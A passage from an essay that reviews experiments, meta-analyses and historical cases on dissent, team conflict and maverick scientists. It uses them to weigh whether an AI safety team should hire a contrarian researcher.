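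Nemeth's account gives the direction of these differences but not their size, so it is hard to tell whether a working team would notice them. Neither experiment shows that dissent made anyone more accurate, because the injury case had no correct answer and the second experiment measured ideas. More and better ideas would help the safety team search for new methods, but advice on whether to release a system must be accurate.

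### Looking for unwelcome evidence

A group that has settled on a preferred option usually looks for information that supports it. This habit would be dangerous in a team that decides which safety tests to run on a finished system.

In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) compared real and staged dissent in a single experiment with 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations. They formed groups of three according to which option each person already favoured. In some groups all three members agreed, and in others one disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate to provide staged dissent.

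Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to stop groups from seeking only supportive information. Confidence seemed to be an important link between disagreement and this effect, presumably because people who are less sure of a choice have more reason to check it. This is better evidence for the safety team than Nemeth's experiments in two respects: the participants were working adults, and the dissenters expressed their own preferences without a script. It still doesn't show whether the groups then chose well.

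### Hidden profiles

To measure whether dissent improves decisions, researchers need a problem with a known answer that a group can find but no member can find alone. They call this a hidden profile.

Suppose three colleagues are choosing between an old and a new safety test. The old test has two advantages, which all three know. The new test has three advantages, but each colleague knows only one, and no two know the same one. Each therefore counts two advantages for the old test and one for the new, and prefers the old. If they pooled what they knew, they would count three for the new test and two for the old.

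Groups are bad at combining information that is split among their members. In the original experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus in 1985, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information. Only 18% did when the information formed a hidden profile, meaning it was split so that no member could identify the best option alone. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) describes two main reasons. Groups often compare preferences and settle on the popular one before anybody has discussed the evidence. When they do discuss it, they mostly bring up facts that everyone already knows or that support what they already prefer.

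Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help, but their groups with conflicting information did no better than the others (12% correct, against 24%). The test was unfair, though, because giving people different facts usually failed to create the intended disagreement. A later reanalysis found that at most 15 of 57 groups had the intended pattern of preferences.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues therefore asked people for their preferences before forming the groups. Students played members of an airline's selection committee choosing among four pilots, each with ten good or bad attributes. The best pilot had seven good attributes and three bad, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student's sheet listed only six attributes per pilot, with three good and three bad for the best pilot and four good and two bad for each of the others. Students studied their sheets for 25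 minutes, then privately named a favourite and handed the sheets in. The researchers then put them into groups of three and told them that one candidate was clearly the best.

The results for the 135 groups were as follows.

| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best pilot | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 | 7% |
| Disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 | 26% |
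| Disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 | 62% |
| Comparison groups whose members had all the information | 19 of 19 | 100% |

The groups whose members disagreed but all started with wrong answers found the right answer more than three times as often as the unanimous groups. On this evidence, contrarians can help a team reach the truth even if they are wrong.

The disagreement seems to have worked by keeping people talking. Groups with dissent discussed the candidates for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for unanimous groups. One unanimous group exchanged no information because its members saw that they agreed and chose their favourite.

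However, the evidence that a mistaken dissenter helps rests on few groups. If one more of the 28 unanimous groups had chosen the right pilot, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. About three-quarters of the groups with mistaken dissenters still got the answer wrong.

The benefit of a dissenter who was right has much stronger statistical support, but the dissenters' skill could also explain it. Only about one student in ten preferred the best pilot after reading the misleading sheet, so the researchers could not assign these students to groups entirely at random. These students had no better information than anyone else, but they may have been better at judging it or at arguing for their choice.

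The rules also gave dissenters unusual power. Each group had to decide unanimously, so two members could not outvote the third. If the safety team decides by majority, its four existing members can outvote the contrarian and would have less reason to keep discussing the contrarian's objections.

It is also unclear whether one dissenter is enough. In the pilot experiment, groups with a lone dissenter did about as well as groups in which all three members disagreed with one another (44% and 43% correct). But in an earlier hidden-profile experiment that several of the same researchers published in 2002, groups with a lone dissenter solved the problem only 5% of the time, compared with 50% for groups in which everyone disagreed. That experiment had only three options, so a group that disagreed completely always had one member who was right.

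### When training does not help and dissent barely does

If dissent works by making people share and weigh more information, training a team to do that might bring the same benefit. Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, tested this by giving a modified version of the pilot problem to 30 groups of three people who already knew each other.

Some groups learned about the bias toward shared information by assembling a jigsaw puzzle that needed pieces only one member held. Others learned about the tendency to stick with first preferences through a puzzle of a house. Each member first worked alone to complete the house in one colour, and the group then found it could complete the puzzle only in a colour nobody had used. An experimenter explained how each puzzle resembled a group decision and asked the members to avoid the mistake it illustrated.

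The trained groups discussed more information than the untrained ones, and the discussion was also less one-sided in groups warned about first preferences. But the trained groups made no better decisions. The best decisions came from groups whose members valued facts that were new to them or went against their preference. The amount of information a group exchanged made almost no difference.

Dissent did not improve decisions overall either. It helped only among the ten untrained groups, and only by a lenient statistical standard. The experiment had so few groups that it could easily have missed a real effect, but it adds little support for the 2006 result.

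Klocke also found that dissent made people's contributions to the discussion more one-sided, even though it made them judge the information more evenly as individuals. In the 2006 experiment, dissent had made discussion less one-sided. Klocke suspects the results differ because of how strongly people held their opinions. Participants in the 2006 experiment all had similar information and probably preferred their candidate only slightly. Klocke gave people clearer reasons to favour different candidates, so they may have argued to win.

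A contrarian researcher who has spent three years on an agenda probably cares about it far more than a student cares about a fictional pilot. The safety team should therefore expect its new colleague to advocate for that agenda and should not rely on them for a balanced account of the evidence. The group may still hear a fair selection of the evidence if every option has an advocate.

### The case for an assigned critic

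A much larger body of research gives more support to devil's advocacy. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also argues for a complete alternative plan. The laboratory experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while case studies in organisations supported dialectical inquiry.

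Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews, including Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments, for the claim that techniques such as devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry improve group decisions. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, likewise report that past research found both techniques better than the "expert" approach, in which managers simply receive an analysis and a recommendation from their staff.

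This is consistent with Nemeth's findings, because an assigned critic can be better than no critic and still be worse than a sincere one.

The experiments also differ in the form of the criticism. In the 1984 experiment *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, participants received the devil's advocate treatment in writing or on videotape. A prepared critique can give people arguments they have not thought of, which may be useful whoever wrote them. Nemeth deliberately removed that advantage by using the same arguments in every condition, so those experiments isolate the effect of sincerity and do not measure the value of the arguments.

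The script also gave the devil's advocate the same arguments as the sincere dissenter. In a real team, without a script, the conventional candidate assigned to attack the team's methods every week would have to invent objections to methods they believe in, whereas the contrarian may have been collecting objections for years. The experiments therefore probably understate the advantage of a real contrarian in this respect.

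A devil's advocate can also help with hidden profiles. *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely. However, these groups also had more personal friction, which undermines one of the main reasons for preferring staged dissent. Waddell and colleagues recommend the technique only for teams already used to constructive criticism, and warn that the benefit may shrink when the right answer is harder to uncover.

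Teams can use both real and staged dissent. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied groups that could keep putting money into a losing course of action. Groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate were less inclined to do so. A safety team that hired a contrarian might still want to assign someone to criticise its plans, including the contrarian's.

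A team that hires the conventional candidate can still demand more than a few minutes of role-played dissent. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment company whose staff, after deciding to buy a stock, spend several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong and then answer questions about them. Nemeth considers this close to authentic dissent because the writers have to seriously consider that they might be wrong. The idea is promising, but an anecdote about one company is much weaker evidence than an experiment.

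Changing a group's norms may also help. Klocke cites an experiment by Tom Postmes, Russell Spears and Sepehr Cihangir in which groups first discussed a policy proposal that almost all of them disliked. The discussion got them into the habit of criticising, and they then did better on a hidden profile task. The safety team could try something similar without hiring anyone.

### Newer experiments

Some researchers have recently used AI as a devil's advocate. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested a system based on a large language model in groups whose members had unequal power (*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*). Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) present a similar system for groups in which social pressure stifles minority opinions (*Amplifying Minority Voices*).

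An AI critic has no career to protect, and colleagues are unlikely to hold a grudge against it. But people probably wouldn't treat it as a sincere dissenter, and sincerity was what mattered in Nemeth's experiments. The first of the two studies examined whether people felt safe, expressed their opinions and were satisfied. Those outcomes are worthwhile, but satisfaction doesn't show that a group made a good decision.

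In *Who Plays Devil's Advocate?*, McIntyre, Hales and Moon (2026) developed a 26-item measure of how inclined a person is to dissent and validated it in four studies with 1,481 participants. If a hiring committee gave it to candidates, a high score would show only that someone tends to disagree. The committee would still need to know whether the person's objections were any good.

The direct comparison between identical arguments from sincere and assigned dissenters still rests largely on Nemeth's two experiments, both published in 2001.

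### From one discussion to a permanent colleague

All of these experiments were short. A session of the 2006 pilot experiment lasted about 100 minutes, after which the students never had to work together again. A new member of a safety team, by contrast, might raise the same objection every week for two years. Colleagues might come to understand it better, or they might stop listening. Studies of lasting teams are more useful for judging which of these happens and how much damage the friction does.

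The experimenters had also told participants that their problem had a correct answer. Once a group had pooled its information, it could see which pilot was best. Alignment researchers often cannot tell who is right even after they have shared everything they know, so their disagreements could last for years, whereas the students took 26 minutes to settle theirs.

No one in these experiments risked a job or a promotion by speaking up. In the pilot experiment, a group that chose badly could lose at most a chance to win a music voucher. Outside the laboratory, people often keep their disagreement to themselves. *The Role of the Dissenting Voter on Jury Deliberation Online* cites research on actual jurors, some of whom voted with the majority although they privately preferred a different verdict. It also describes the classic conformity experiments, in which people were much less likely to go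 along with a mistaken majority if even one other person disagreed with it. A contrarian who speaks openly might therefore encourage a quieter colleague who already has doubts to voice them, an effect that none of the hidden-profile experiments could detect.

The largest gap is that nobody in these experiments hired a dissenter. The researchers either wrote the dissenter's lines or grouped people by their opinion on one question. Someone who prefers a different pilot may not reject their field's main assumptions, or be unusually stubborn, overconfident or original. The experiments therefore support including disagreement when a group makes a decision, but give much less support for recruiting a particular type of person to provide it.

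In Nemeth's second experiment, a devil's advocate who sincerely believed the assigned position had no more effect than one who was pretending, because the group knew the position had been assigned. Similarly, if the safety team introduces its new colleague as the resident contrarian, the other four may see every objection as part of the job and give it less weight. It would be wiser to hire the person to work on their research agenda and let them object when they actually disagree.

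## Studies of diversity and conflict in working teams

Working teams have salaries, deadlines and a history together, unlike the students in laboratory experiments who chose an imaginary pilot. Researchers mostly study existing teams, measuring how much the members differ or argue and whether this correlates with the team's performance. Because the members weren't assigned at random, causes are harder to identify than in a laboratory.

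### Diversity and average performance

The largest review of team diversity, *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024), combines 2,638 results from 615 reports. It is a registered report, meaning that a journal accepted the plan before the researchers began collecting data. This left them less freedom to choose the analysis that gave the most striking answer.

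Each result is expressed as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A positive correlation means that more diverse teams tend to perform better, and a negative one means that they tend to perform worse. A correlation of zero means that a team's diversity does not help predict its performance.

The average correlation was 0.024. It was 0.014 for demographic diversity (such as age and gender), 0.020 for cognitive diversity, and 0.042 for job-related diversity (members' functions and how long they have worked there). All are well below 0.1, the minimum Wallrich and colleagues had set in advance for a substantial correlation.

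Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that goes along with variation in diversity. For a correlation of 0.024, that share is about 0.06%. If diversity and performance both follow a bell curve, about 51 of every 100 teams with above-average diversity would also perform above average, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. A correlation of 0.1 would raise the number only to 53.

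The correlation was slightly higher for the kinds of work a safety team does. It was 0.058 for research and development teams, compared with 0.020 for other teams, and 0.056 for outcomes involving creativity and innovation. Results for cognitive diversity were also somewhat better on complex tasks. But a correlation of 0.058 still means only about 52 teams in 100, and the advantage for research teams came mainly from mixing people with different jobs rather than from cognitive diversity.

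The correlations vary widely around these averages. Wallrich and colleagues estimated that the middle 80% run from −0.17 to 0.22, or from about 45 teams in 100 to 57. Diversity is therefore associated with noticeably better performance in some cases and noticeably worse in others, and they could explain little of this variation. They had planned to test whether diversity helps more when members feel safe speaking up, which is an important question for safety teams, but too few studies had reported how safe members felt.

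### What counts as cognitive diversity

Of the results on cognitive diversity in this review, 32% were about members' level of education, 28% were about the subject of their degrees, and the rest were about traits such as personality, values and intelligence. None of these categories covers whether members reject the assumptions of their field, as a contrarian researcher might.

A marine biologist who retrained in alignment and agreed with all the standard texts would raise a team's score on this measure, but a contrarian with the same computer science degree as the other four members would not change it. The average of 0.020 is therefore weak evidence for or against contrarians.

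The review also looked for straight-line relationships, in which each extra bit of diversity has the same effect. A hiring committee has the narrower question of what happens when a team with no contrarians gets one. The first contrarian might be very useful and the fourth might make the team unmanageable, in which case a straight line through all the data could be almost flat. Of the 534 English-language reports in the review, only 33 tested for a curve, and only one of those properly checked for a point at which more diversity began to hurt.

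Wallrich and colleagues reasonably argue that if diversity strongly affected performance in most teams, the two would probably be substantially correlated, and they are not. Supporters of recruiting contrarians therefore need evidence about contrarians in particular and cannot rely on the general business case for diversity.

### Arguments about the work and arguments about people

Studies of conflict come closer to the question because researchers ask team members how much they disagree. In *The paradox of team conflict revisited*, Yuan, Yin and Sun (2025) combined 268 samples of teams and distinguished four kinds of conflict. Task conflict is disagreement about the content and goals of the work. Relationship conflict is personal friction, process conflict is about how to do the work and who should do what, and status conflict is about who ranks above whom.

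| Kind of conflict | Average correlation with performance (95% interval) | Range for the middle 80% of settings | Of 100 teams with above-average conflict, number performing above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | −0.09 (−0.14 to −0.04) | −0.48 to 0.30 | 47 |
| Relationship | −0.28 (−0.32 to −0.24) | −0.61 to 0.05 | 41 |
| Process | −0.33 (−0.41 to −0.24) | −0.61 to −0.04 | 39 |
| Status | −0.38 (−0.50 to −0.26) | −0.61 to −0.15 | 38 |

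The last column again assumes a bell curve. The 95% interval shows how uncertain the average is, and the 80% range shows how much the correlation varies between settings. The status figures are the least reliable because they come from only 15 samples.

Contrarians are supposed to provide task conflict, and researchers have changed their minds about it twice. In 2003, Carsten De Dreu and Laurie Weingart averaged 25 samples and found a correlation of −0.23 between task conflict and team performance, which discouraged people who had hoped that arguing about the work was good for teams. In 2012, Frank de Wit and colleagues averaged 95 samples and found a correlation of −0.01, or practically nothing. Yuan and colleagues had 211 samples and found a correlation between those two.

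The wide range across settings helps explain why the average moved so much. If the true correlation varies as widely as Yuan and colleagues estimate, an average of 25 samples can easily be off by 0.12 in either direction just because of which teams were studied. De Dreu and Weingart's published interval allowed for an error of only 0.03.

The range of correlations across settings is also more useful to a hiring committee than the average. If the correlations follow a bell curve, task conflict is associated with better performance in about 38% of settings and worse performance in the rest. Status conflict is associated with better performance in only about 1%. The safety team would therefore like to know what the 38% of settings have in common.

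Part of the reason some teams handle disagreement better is that their members do not take it personally. Task conflict had a more negative correlation with performance in samples where it was more strongly correlated with relationship conflict. On Yuan and colleagues' estimate, if the correlation between the two kinds of conflict were 0.3 in one group of teams and 0.8 in another, the correlation between task conflict and performance would be about 0.2 lower in the second group. That difference is more than twice the size of the average correlation between task conflict and performance. The effect shrank but did not disappear when they accounted for other differences between the studies.

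Yuan and colleagues give two reasons why the combination might do extra harm. Team members have limited attention, and managing a feud leaves them less of it for the problem. People in a feud are also likely to mistake a technical objection for a personal attack. If a colleague says that a safety test rests on a false assumption, and its designer hears an accusation of incompetence, the designer will defend the test and nobody will check the assumption.

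Results also depend on how the questionnaires are worded. The most common one asks about conflicts and disagreements in general, while a newer one asks about debates and discussions of the work. In studies that used the newer questionnaire, the correlation between task conflict and performance was about 0.29 higher, and task conflict overlapped much less with relationship conflict. Some of the apparent harm from arguing about the work may therefore come from questions that also measure hostility.

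This partly reconciles the surveys with the hidden-profile experiments, in which disagreement helped groups find the right answer. The experimenters knew what each member preferred, whereas the surveys measured how much conflict members felt. Two researchers could disagree completely about a test, discuss it calmly for half an hour and report no conflict.

Other conditions also favour the five-person safety team. Task conflict was associated with worse performance in larger teams and in teams doing routine production or service work. But Yuan and colleagues found no significant positive correlation between task conflict and any aspect of performance, including innovation. They also tested many possible explanations for the variation without preregistering their analysis plan, so some of the conditions they identified may not replicate.

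### Quarrels that follow failure

These correlations could arise because poor performance causes conflict, rather than the reverse. Members of a team that has missed two deadlines, for example, may start arguing and blaming each other. An incompetent manager or an impossible project could also cause both the conflict and the poor performance.

Team members may remember more arguments if they think their team is doing badly, and may rate its performance lower if they have just had an argument. Two of Yuan and colleagues' comparisons suggest that these effects account for some of the negative correlation between task conflict and performance. The correlation was about 0.14 less negative when researchers measured task conflict first and performance later than when they measured both at the same time. It was also about 0.18 less negative when someone outside the team judged performance than when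 the members rated it themselves.

Both differences are larger than the overall average of −0.09. That average does not justify concluding that a contrarian who argues about the work will make a team perform worse.

The case against personal friction is stronger, since its correlation with poor performance is three times as large. The correlation was weaker by about 0.17 with outside ratings, but a drop of that size would not normally be enough to remove it. In the studies that measured conflict more than once, the correlation grew stronger over time. This could mean that friction gradually harms a team's performance, or that repeated failure gives people new reasons to dislike each other. Either way, a manager has good reason to deal with friction early.

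### Differing at the right time

A team might also benefit from disagreement at one stage of a project and suffer from it at another. Lix, Goldberg and colleagues tested this in *Aligning Differences* with 117 teams of freelance software developers at Gigster, an online company. The teams typically had five members, who lived in different countries and communicated almost entirely through a messaging service, so the researchers could analyse more than 800,000 messages.

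They used a language model that places each word in a mathematical space, with words of similar meaning close together. For each day, they averaged the positions of all the words a person had written to get one point per person. The distance between two people is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their points, so it is zero when both points lie in the same direction. The team's "discursive diversity" is the average of these distances, and it measures how far apart the members were in what they were talking about.

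The teams worked towards a new milestone roughly every two weeks. They spent the first third of that time planning the work, the middle third looking for solutions to problems, and the last third putting the pieces together. The researchers counted a milestone as a success if the team delivered it on time and the client accepted it.

Discursive diversity did not predict success across a whole milestone because its effects at different stages cancelled out. In the middle stage, teams with discursive diversity one standard deviation above the average had a 47% predicted chance of success, compared with 37% for teams one standard deviation below it. In the planning and finishing stages, the predicted chance was 37% for the more diverse teams and 46% for the less diverse ones. Opposite effects may also be cancelling out in some of the near-zero averages in the larger reviews.

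Teams also did better when their members shifted by similar amounts between stages. They had a 53% chance of success, compared with 40% for teams in which some members shifted a lot and others hardly at all. A contrarian who is still proposing new approaches while the others are trying to finish could create this mismatch, and so could four colleagues who never start looking for new approaches.

The statistical model compares each team's milestones with one another, so the result cannot simply mean that better teams talk differently. However, Lix and colleagues acknowledge that a team that expects to succeed may feel freer to explore, while one that knows it will be late may narrow its ambitions. They suggest testing this with an experiment that prompts randomly chosen teams to diverge more or less. The measure also tracks what people talk about rather than what they believe, and a designer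 and a database engineer can use very different words even when they agree.

The safety team does both kinds of work when it advises on releases. Deciding which dangers to test for is a search for ideas, while running the agreed tests and writing the report before a deadline is mostly coordination. On this evidence, the contrarian's objections would be most useful when the team is choosing its tests, but the team would still need a way to hear a serious objection on the last day. In the Gigster data, a developer who delayed a delivery because of a fault the client would never have noticed would have counted as a failure.

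Even well-timed dissent will not help much if the team ignores the contrarian. In *Minority Dissent and Team Innovation* (2001), Carsten De Dreu and Michael West studied self-managed teams in one study and teams drawn from several departments in another. In both, teams with more minority dissent introduced more innovations, but only if their members took a large part in making decisions. Their explanation is that dissent gets people thinking differently, and participation leads the team to act on the resulting ideas.

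These studies are also correlational, and they measured innovation, which is weak evidence of whether a team's safety judgements are correct. They do suggest that hiring a contrarian into a team whose leader makes all the decisions is unlikely to be worthwhile.

### Unusual ideas and abrasive conduct

People sometimes put up with a rude colleague because they think rudeness and originality go together. Hunter and Cushenbery (2015), in *Is Being a Jerk Necessary for Originality?*, tested whether they do in two laboratory studies with 201 and 291 participants. In the first, disagreeable people's ideas were generally no more original than anyone else's, but their groups were more likely to use them.

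In the second study, participants worked online with the experimenters' accomplices. The accomplices varied how original their own ideas were and how they responded to other people's. Disagreeable participants shared more original ideas only when the accomplices were unsupportive and offered original ideas of their own. When the accomplices were both supportive and creative, disagreeable participants made less creative proposals, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Disagreeable Personality Can Help Get Original Ideas Noticed*.

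A disagreeable contrarian may therefore have an advantage in a team that is hostile to new ideas. The team could get the same benefit by being less hostile, and could then hire from a much larger group of people. The first study is rather worrying for release advice. If groups use disagreeable people's ideas more often although those ideas are no more original, the extra influence comes from forcefulness rather than from the ideas. The British Psychological Society also pointed out that the benefits appeared over a very short time and might not last through months or years of working together.

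Research on lasting teams suggests that one disruptive member can harm the whole group. *How, When, and Why Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Felps, Mitchell and Byington, 2006) reviews this evidence, including a study of 51 manufacturing teams in which Murray Barrick and colleagues examined the agreeableness score of each team's least agreeable member. Teams in which this score was lower tended to have more conflict (r = −0.51), worse communication (r = 0.50) and worse performance (r = 0.32). The lowest score predicted measures such as conflict and communication much better than the team's average did.

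The correlation of 0.32 with performance is about thirteen times the average correlation for diversity. But it comes from only 51 teams, so its 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.05 to 0.55, and factory work is very different from research. Felps and colleagues also concede that most findings of this kind were incidental results of studies designed to test something else.

Their definition of a disruptive member, which is useful for hiring, covers people who persistently withhold effort, express negative moods and attitudes, or break important norms of respect by, for example, making fun of colleagues or embarrassing them in public. It explicitly excludes people with "divergent opinions" about how to reach the group's goals, because such opinions may help the group. The University of Washington's *Rotten to the core* (2007) also distinguishes "bad apples" from "positive deviants", who challenge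 the status quo and help start innovations, although colleagues may not always appreciate them.

The same article describes what gave Will Felps the idea. His wife worked in an unfriendly office where one man constantly made fun of people. When he was away ill for several days, her colleagues started helping each other and going out for drinks after work, and when he came back, they stopped. Until then she had not thought he was especially important. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that colleagues may not realise how much one person affects them, so a manager who only asks whether everything is all right may not find out.

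Felps and colleagues think the damage is greatest when the rest of the group cannot correct or remove the person, for instance because of that person's seniority or expertise. A contrarian researcher could easily be in this position. If only the contrarian understands the new research agenda, the rest of the team may put up with conduct they would not accept from someone they could replace. Before hiring, the team should therefore decide who will step in if that happens.

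Felps recommended checking references and using personality tests to screen out people who score very low on agreeableness. Checking references seems better. Felps and colleagues argue that behaviour does the harm, and that people can often act against their personality, at least for a while. A test would also reject some candidates who are blunt about evidence but considerate towards people. The hiring committee could ask former colleagues whether the candidate had ever humiliated anyone, and whether they would want to work with the candidate again.

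### Rare disasters and average performance

The studies in these reviews measure ordinary performance. Yuan and colleagues sorted their results into team effectiveness, decision quality, financial results, innovativeness, student grades and scores in simulations. These measures suit most teams, but the most important outcome for a safety team may be a mistake that happens once in many years, which a measure of average performance can miss.

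Suppose a safety team with a conventional recruit overlooks a serious fault in 2 of every 100 systems it reviews. With a contrarian recruit, it overlooks a serious fault in only 1 of every 100, but arguments make each review take a week longer. If researchers followed many teams of both kinds through 20 reviews each, about 67% of the conventional teams and 82% of the contrarian teams would overlook no serious faults. Most teams of either kind would have a perfect safety record, and the obvious difference would be that the contrarian teams were slower. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in overlooked faults, the researchers would need about 2,300 reviews by each kind of team.

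In this example, over 100 reviews, the contrarian prevents one serious mistake and adds 100 weeks of delay. That delay is worthwhile if the mistake could injure a lot of people, but not if the company could repair the damage in a few days.

The same weakness in the data could hide the harm done by a dangerous contrarian. Someone who thinks the field worries too much might persuade the team to drop some of its tests. Each review would then take a week less, but the team would miss 3 in 100 faults instead of 2. A study that scored teams on speed and client satisfaction would probably rank that team first.

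## The record of maverick scientists

The historical record includes some of the rare outcomes that studies of ordinary teams miss, such as a discovery that overturns a field or a mistake that costs many lives. Supporters of recruiting contrarians often cite Barry Marshall, an Australian doctor who swallowed bacteria to show that they could cause stomach disease and later won a Nobel Prize. Sceptics can point to Peter Duesberg, an eminent biologist who insisted that HIV does not cause AIDS.

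Supporters and critics of recruiting contrarians can both find examples that favor their view, so it helps to ask the same questions about each one: what the field believed, what evidence the dissenter had, how researchers tested the claim, how long that took, and what harm came from being wrong.

### Bacteria in the stomach

In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed ulcers of the stomach and duodenum (the first part of the intestine) on excess acid, brought on by stress, diet or smoking. They also assumed the stomach was too acidic for bacteria. Acid-reducing drugs healed most ulcers, which seemed to support the theory, but the ulcers tended to come back once patients stopped taking the drugs.

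Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, had been seeing curved bacteria in samples of stomach lining since 1979. He and Marshall, then a trainee physician, took samples from 100 patients who were having their stomachs examined. They found the bacteria in 58 of them, including almost everyone with an ulcer, and published the result in The Lancet in 1984.

Finding the bacteria in ulcer patients did not show that the bacteria caused ulcers, since they might simply grow better in a stomach that was already damaged. Marshall therefore drank a culture of them. Within days he was vomiting, and a new sample of his stomach lining, which had been healthy before, showed inflammation. But he did not develop an ulcer, and a test on one person is limited evidence.

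In 1988, Marshall, Warren and colleagues reported a much better test, a trial of 100 infected patients with duodenal ulcers. They randomly assigned the patients to an acid-reducing drug or a bismuth compound, and added either an antibiotic or a placebo. Among patients who still had the bacteria after treatment, 84% of healed ulcers came back within a year, compared with 21% among patients whose infection had cleared.

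In 1994, ten years after the Lancet paper, a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. If Marshall and Warren had been wrong, some patients in a trial would have taken a short course of antibiotics without benefit. The field's mistake did far more harm, because people with a curable infection took acid-reducing drugs for years or had surgery.

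### A forbidden pattern

Crystallographers used to define a crystal as a pattern of atoms that repeats at regular intervals, like tiles on a floor. Square or hexagonal tiles can cover a floor without gaps, but regular pentagons cannot. For the same reason, a crystal could look the same after a quarter or a sixth of a turn, but not after a fifth or a tenth.

In April 1982, Dan Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist working at the US National Bureau of Standards, passed a beam of electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. The beam produced bright spots in rings of ten, a pattern ruled out by the definition of a crystal at the time. The obvious explanation was that several ordinary crystals had grown together at different angles. Shechtman looked for them and found none.

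After Dan Shechtman found an alloy with a symmetry thought impossible in crystals, the head of his research group asked him to leave, and the first journal he tried rejected his paper. He and three colleagues published the result in another journal in November 1984. Any well-equipped laboratory could then make the alloy and test the claim, and several soon did. Linus Pauling, one of the most famous chemists alive, still maintained that the samples were ordinary crystals grown together. By 1987, other researchers had made samples large enough to examine with X-rays, which crystallographers trusted more than electron beams. In 1992, the International Union of Crystallography changed its definition of a crystal to include these materials, which had become known as quasicrystals.

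This also took about ten years. An error on either side would have wasted some research time and hurt a few careers.

### A dissenter with a president's attention

By 1987, nearly all AIDS researchers accepted that HIV caused the disease. Duesberg, a National Academy of Sciences member at the University of California, Berkeley, disagreed. *HIV Denial in the COVID Era* explains that people often trace the start of a proper denial movement to an article he published that year. The article concluded that the virus was "not sufficient to cause AIDS" and that there was no good evidence it was necessary. Duesberg argued that HIV infected too few cells to do so much damage, and he later blamed AIDS on recreational drugs and on AZT, a medicine doctors used to treat the disease.

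If recreational drugs caused AIDS, HIV should make little difference to people whose drug use was the same. In Britain, many men with haemophilia, a bleeding disorder, had caught HIV from contaminated blood products. Sarah Darby and colleagues reported in 1995 that about 8 in every 1,000 uninfected men with severe haemophilia died each year, both before and after the virus arrived. Among infected men with severe haemophilia, the annual death rate had reached about 81 in every 1,000 by the early 1990s. Randomised trials also showed that AZT reduced transmission from mothers to babies, and later studies found that combinations of HIV drugs worked very well for people with AIDS.

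AIDS researchers engaged with Duesberg's claims, but harshly. Barinaga's *Good Scientists, Bad Science?* describes eight leading AIDS researchers meeting in Washington to discuss them. One participant, the Berkeley biologist Harry Rubin, said the purpose was "to lynch Peter Duesberg". According to Gulf Today's *Farewell to Duesberg a godfather of scientific disinformation* (2026), when a journalist asked Robert Gallo, a co-discoverer of HIV, to respond to one of Duesberg's statements, he replied, "I cannot respond without shrieking." Shechtman's colleagues had also been hostile to him, so a hiring committee can learn very little from how angry a candidate has made people.

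Duesberg's error became much more dangerous when a government acted on similar beliefs. In 1999, South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, said that AZT was toxic and that the government would not provide it. In 2000, he convened a panel on the cause of AIDS, and *Questioning the HIV-AIDS Hypothesis* notes that Duesberg was a member. More than 5,000 scientists and clinicians signed a declaration that HIV was the cause. *“Make America Healthy Again” will make the world sicker* describes how the government dismissed the declaration and promoted the few scientists who agreed with the government's position. The government also restricted the use of nevirapine, a drug that protects babies from infection, although the manufacturer had offered it free.

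Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, worked out how many people died as a result. For each year from 2000 to 2005, they multiplied the number of AIDS deaths by the gap between the share of patients who could feasibly have had treatment and the share who did:

lives lost = AIDS deaths × (feasible treatment rate − actual treatment rate)

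In 2005, for example, about 320,000 people died. The actual treatment rate was 23%, and Chigwedere and colleagues thought 50% was feasible, which gives 320,000 × 0.27, or 86,400 lives. The six-year total was 334,300. They also estimated that about 35,000 babies were born with HIV because the government did not offer nevirapine in time.

The total depends mainly on how many patients South Africa could feasibly have reached. If it could have reached only 40% by 2005, the total falls to 226,800. If it could have matched the 71% that neighbouring Namibia achieved, the total rises to about 503,300. Nicoli Nattrass used a different method, comparing the country with the Western Cape, a province that defied the national policy. Her estimate of 343,000 preventable deaths between 1999 and 2007, reported by the campaigning website AIDSTruth, is close to the main figure. A later model in *Estimating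 the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends* estimates that a swift, thorough programme would have prevented about 480,000 deaths, but it runs to 2014 and therefore includes delays that had nothing to do with denial.

Not all of these deaths can be attributed to Duesberg. Chigwedere and colleagues estimated the effect of the government's decisions, and mention Duesberg only as one of the few scientists who disagreed with the consensus. Smith and Novella (2007), in *HIV Denial in the Internet Era*, point out that Mbeki's ideas came at least partly from material he found online. The idea was so deadly because it reached someone who could act on it for a whole country and who ignored almost everybody else. A safety team directly advises the people who decide on a release, so a mistaken contrarian on the team is closer to decision-makers than a mistaken professor usually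 is.

### Rays that only believers could see

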